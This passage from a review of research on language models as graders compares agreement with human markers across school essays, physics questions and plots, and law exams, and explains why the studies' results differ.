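The correction may also fail elsewhere. In the school essays, human scores rose with length much more than the models' scores did. OpRaise found the opposite. Models gave higher marks to longer essays, while human marks hardly depended on length. One possible reason is that weak writers at school often stop early, while university students usually write to a word limit.

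Stronger models may need less correction. On 50 of the school essays, Claude Fable 5.1, since superseded, reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734 without any human-scored examples. But the sample is small, and the confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

### Short answers, essays and plots in physics

Yeadon and colleagues studied only physics but varied the type of work. Five models marked each piece, and the researchers averaged their marks. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, all since superseded. The table shows the average error as a share of the available marks, and how well the models' ranking of the work matched the human ranking.

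| Work | Material supplied | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | None | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| | Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| | False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |
| 771 university exam questions | None | 21.6% | 0.70 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | None | 13.4% | 0.09 |
| | Marking guidance | 12.9% | −0.04 |
| | Guidance and marked examples | 3.2% | 0.03 |

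The grader with the lowest error in the table could not tell good essays from bad ones. The marked examples showed the models what marks people usually give, so they gave similar marks to almost every script. The human marks vary so little that a grader giving every script the average mark would have an error of only about 2.3%.

The human markers could not rank these essays reliably either. Five people marked every script, and the marks from any two of them differed by 6.8 points on average, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. The essay results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models judge essays, because the human marks contain almost no stable ranking to match. Yeadon and colleagues advise checking whether human markers agree on a task before asking whether a model can mark it.

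The models did much better at grading 1,400 plots that students and older models produced for a laboratory course. The three models that could read images had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the human marks. A plot has visible features to check, such as labels, units and a sensible scale, and the models also saw the code and text that came before it.

For the short questions, models tended to rely on whatever solution they received, even one made false by a simple change such as a reversed sign or a doubled value. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had marked fully correct, because it did not match the false solution.

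Even a correct solution can make a grader too rigid. Without one, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With one, they did this for only 2, but the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook answer was 9.4. A rubric that states how much rounding is acceptable would prevent this error.

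The type of work also determines whether disagreement between models is a useful warning of marking errors. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most contained 59% of the total marking error. On the plots, choosing answers by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and on the essays it was worse. If a question has one right answer and two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but two different marks for an essay may both be reasonable.

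The results for the written questions probably overstate how well the models would grade in a real class. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers being graded, and students make different mistakes.

### What a marking scheme adds in law

Legal answers are as long as essays, but an examiner can write a detailed marking scheme for each case. In Nagl's review, such task-specific material brought model graders closer to human graders than anything else did. The table shows three comparisons with GPT-5, which has since been superseded. The German results come from *GradeLegal* (2026) and the American ones from *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026).

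| Exam | Scripts | Measure | Without a scheme or rubric | With one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal law, take-home | 71 | QWK | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| German public law, mock exam | 16 | QWK | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Four US law school finals | 205 | Correlation | 0.66–0.80 | 0.78–0.93 |

For the German exams, the model received a sample solution along with the scheme. The agreement of 0.91 equals that between the human graders of those scripts, but with only 16 scripts it could easily have been much lower. The gain also depends on the model, since the same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

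*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, used ten general criteria and a reference solution. The grading model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average score of three human reviewers. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the reported figures imply that a fourth reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.73 with the same average, so by this measure the model was about as good as another reviewer.

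A model grader's good agreement on ordinary answers may not extend to unusual ones. German examination law protects a defensible solution that departs from the reference, and forbids examiners from penalising the same error twice. BenGER's prompt includes the rule against penalising an error twice, but it also calls the reference solution the benchmark. Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested whether a model grader handles either case correctly.

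A model can also overlook an error that should fail the whole answer. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a committee gave three model-written court judgments between 8 and 37 points out of 100, failing all of them for fundamental errors. A model grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. Adding up points for each part of a judgment can produce this result, because a badly wrong decision may still contain many of the expected parts. The marking scheme therefore needs to specify in advance which errors fail the whole answer.

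### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model is unlikely to explain why the GCSE results are so much better than OpRaise's, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models. Model choice matters more when the models differ widely. On the same school essays, the QWK of the open-weight models ranged from 0.27 to 0.60.

Length explains only part of the gap. In physics, the error grew with the number of marks available, but the number of marks accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Some GCSE English questions are worth 40 marks and require a whole story or description, yet the models agreed with the examiners about as well as the examiners agreed with each other.

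The mark scheme is probably a more important difference. The GCSE examiners and models used the same scheme for each question. The scheme for the story gave 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. The OpRaise essays were written for 87 different assignments, and the rubric described levels of performance on broad qualities. Markers in one module may expect things that markers in another do not, and a model given only the rubric has no information about these differences.

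The studies calculated agreement differently, which adds to the gap. Fox and colleagues calculated QWK separately for each question, with about 100 answers per question, and averaged the results. OpRaise pooled each university's essays from different modules. If one module's marker is five points stricter than another's, pooling counts the difference as a disagreement with the model, even if the model ranks the essays within each module perfectly. The GCSE sample also covered the full range of attainment, which raises QWK because it is easier to separate very strong answers from very weak ones than to rank similar essays.

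The human marks used for comparison also differ between studies. The GCSE answers had two independent marks each, the OpRaise essays had one official mark, and Kay and colleagues used a single marker. When an essay has only one mark and the marker is unusually harsh or generous, the whole difference between that mark and the model's is treated as model error. Some of the apparent error in university essays is therefore human error, though these studies can't show how much.

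For these reasons, a teacher can't infer from the GCSE figures how well a model would mark a psychology essay, or from the Cambridge figures how it would do at Nottingham. OpRaise recommends that each university test a model on its own assessments before using it.

### The same wrong mark every time

A model can mark consistently without marking accurately. OpRaise had the models mark 100 essays again over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The marks were this consistent partly because the researchers had reduced the randomness of the output as far as possible. They were still far from the human marks.

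Kay and colleagues found that marks were fairly consistent even in an ordinary chat window. When each model marked each of 15 essays five times, an essay's overall mark typically varied by about 1.5 points with GPT-4o and 2 points with GPT-5.1 Instant. This variation is small compared with the gaps of more than 20 points between some of the models' marks and the human marks. Marks for single criteria were less stable, especially with GPT-5.1 Instant.

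Agreement between different models can mislead in the same way. In OpRaise, every pair of models agreed at a QWK above 0.74, but their combined marks agreed with human marks at only 0.33 to 0.61. Neither voting nor deferral can correct errors that all the models share.

Agreement among models may also hide a real dispute. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners read an answer differently because the grading rules did not cover the case. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible.

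Some consistent errors are easy to correct. A teacher can add five points if a grader is always five points too harsh, or stretch the scale if it ranks the essays correctly but bunches the marks too closely together. Neither correction changes the order of the essays. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models' ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the human ranking, so rescaling could not have brought the models' marks close to the human marks.
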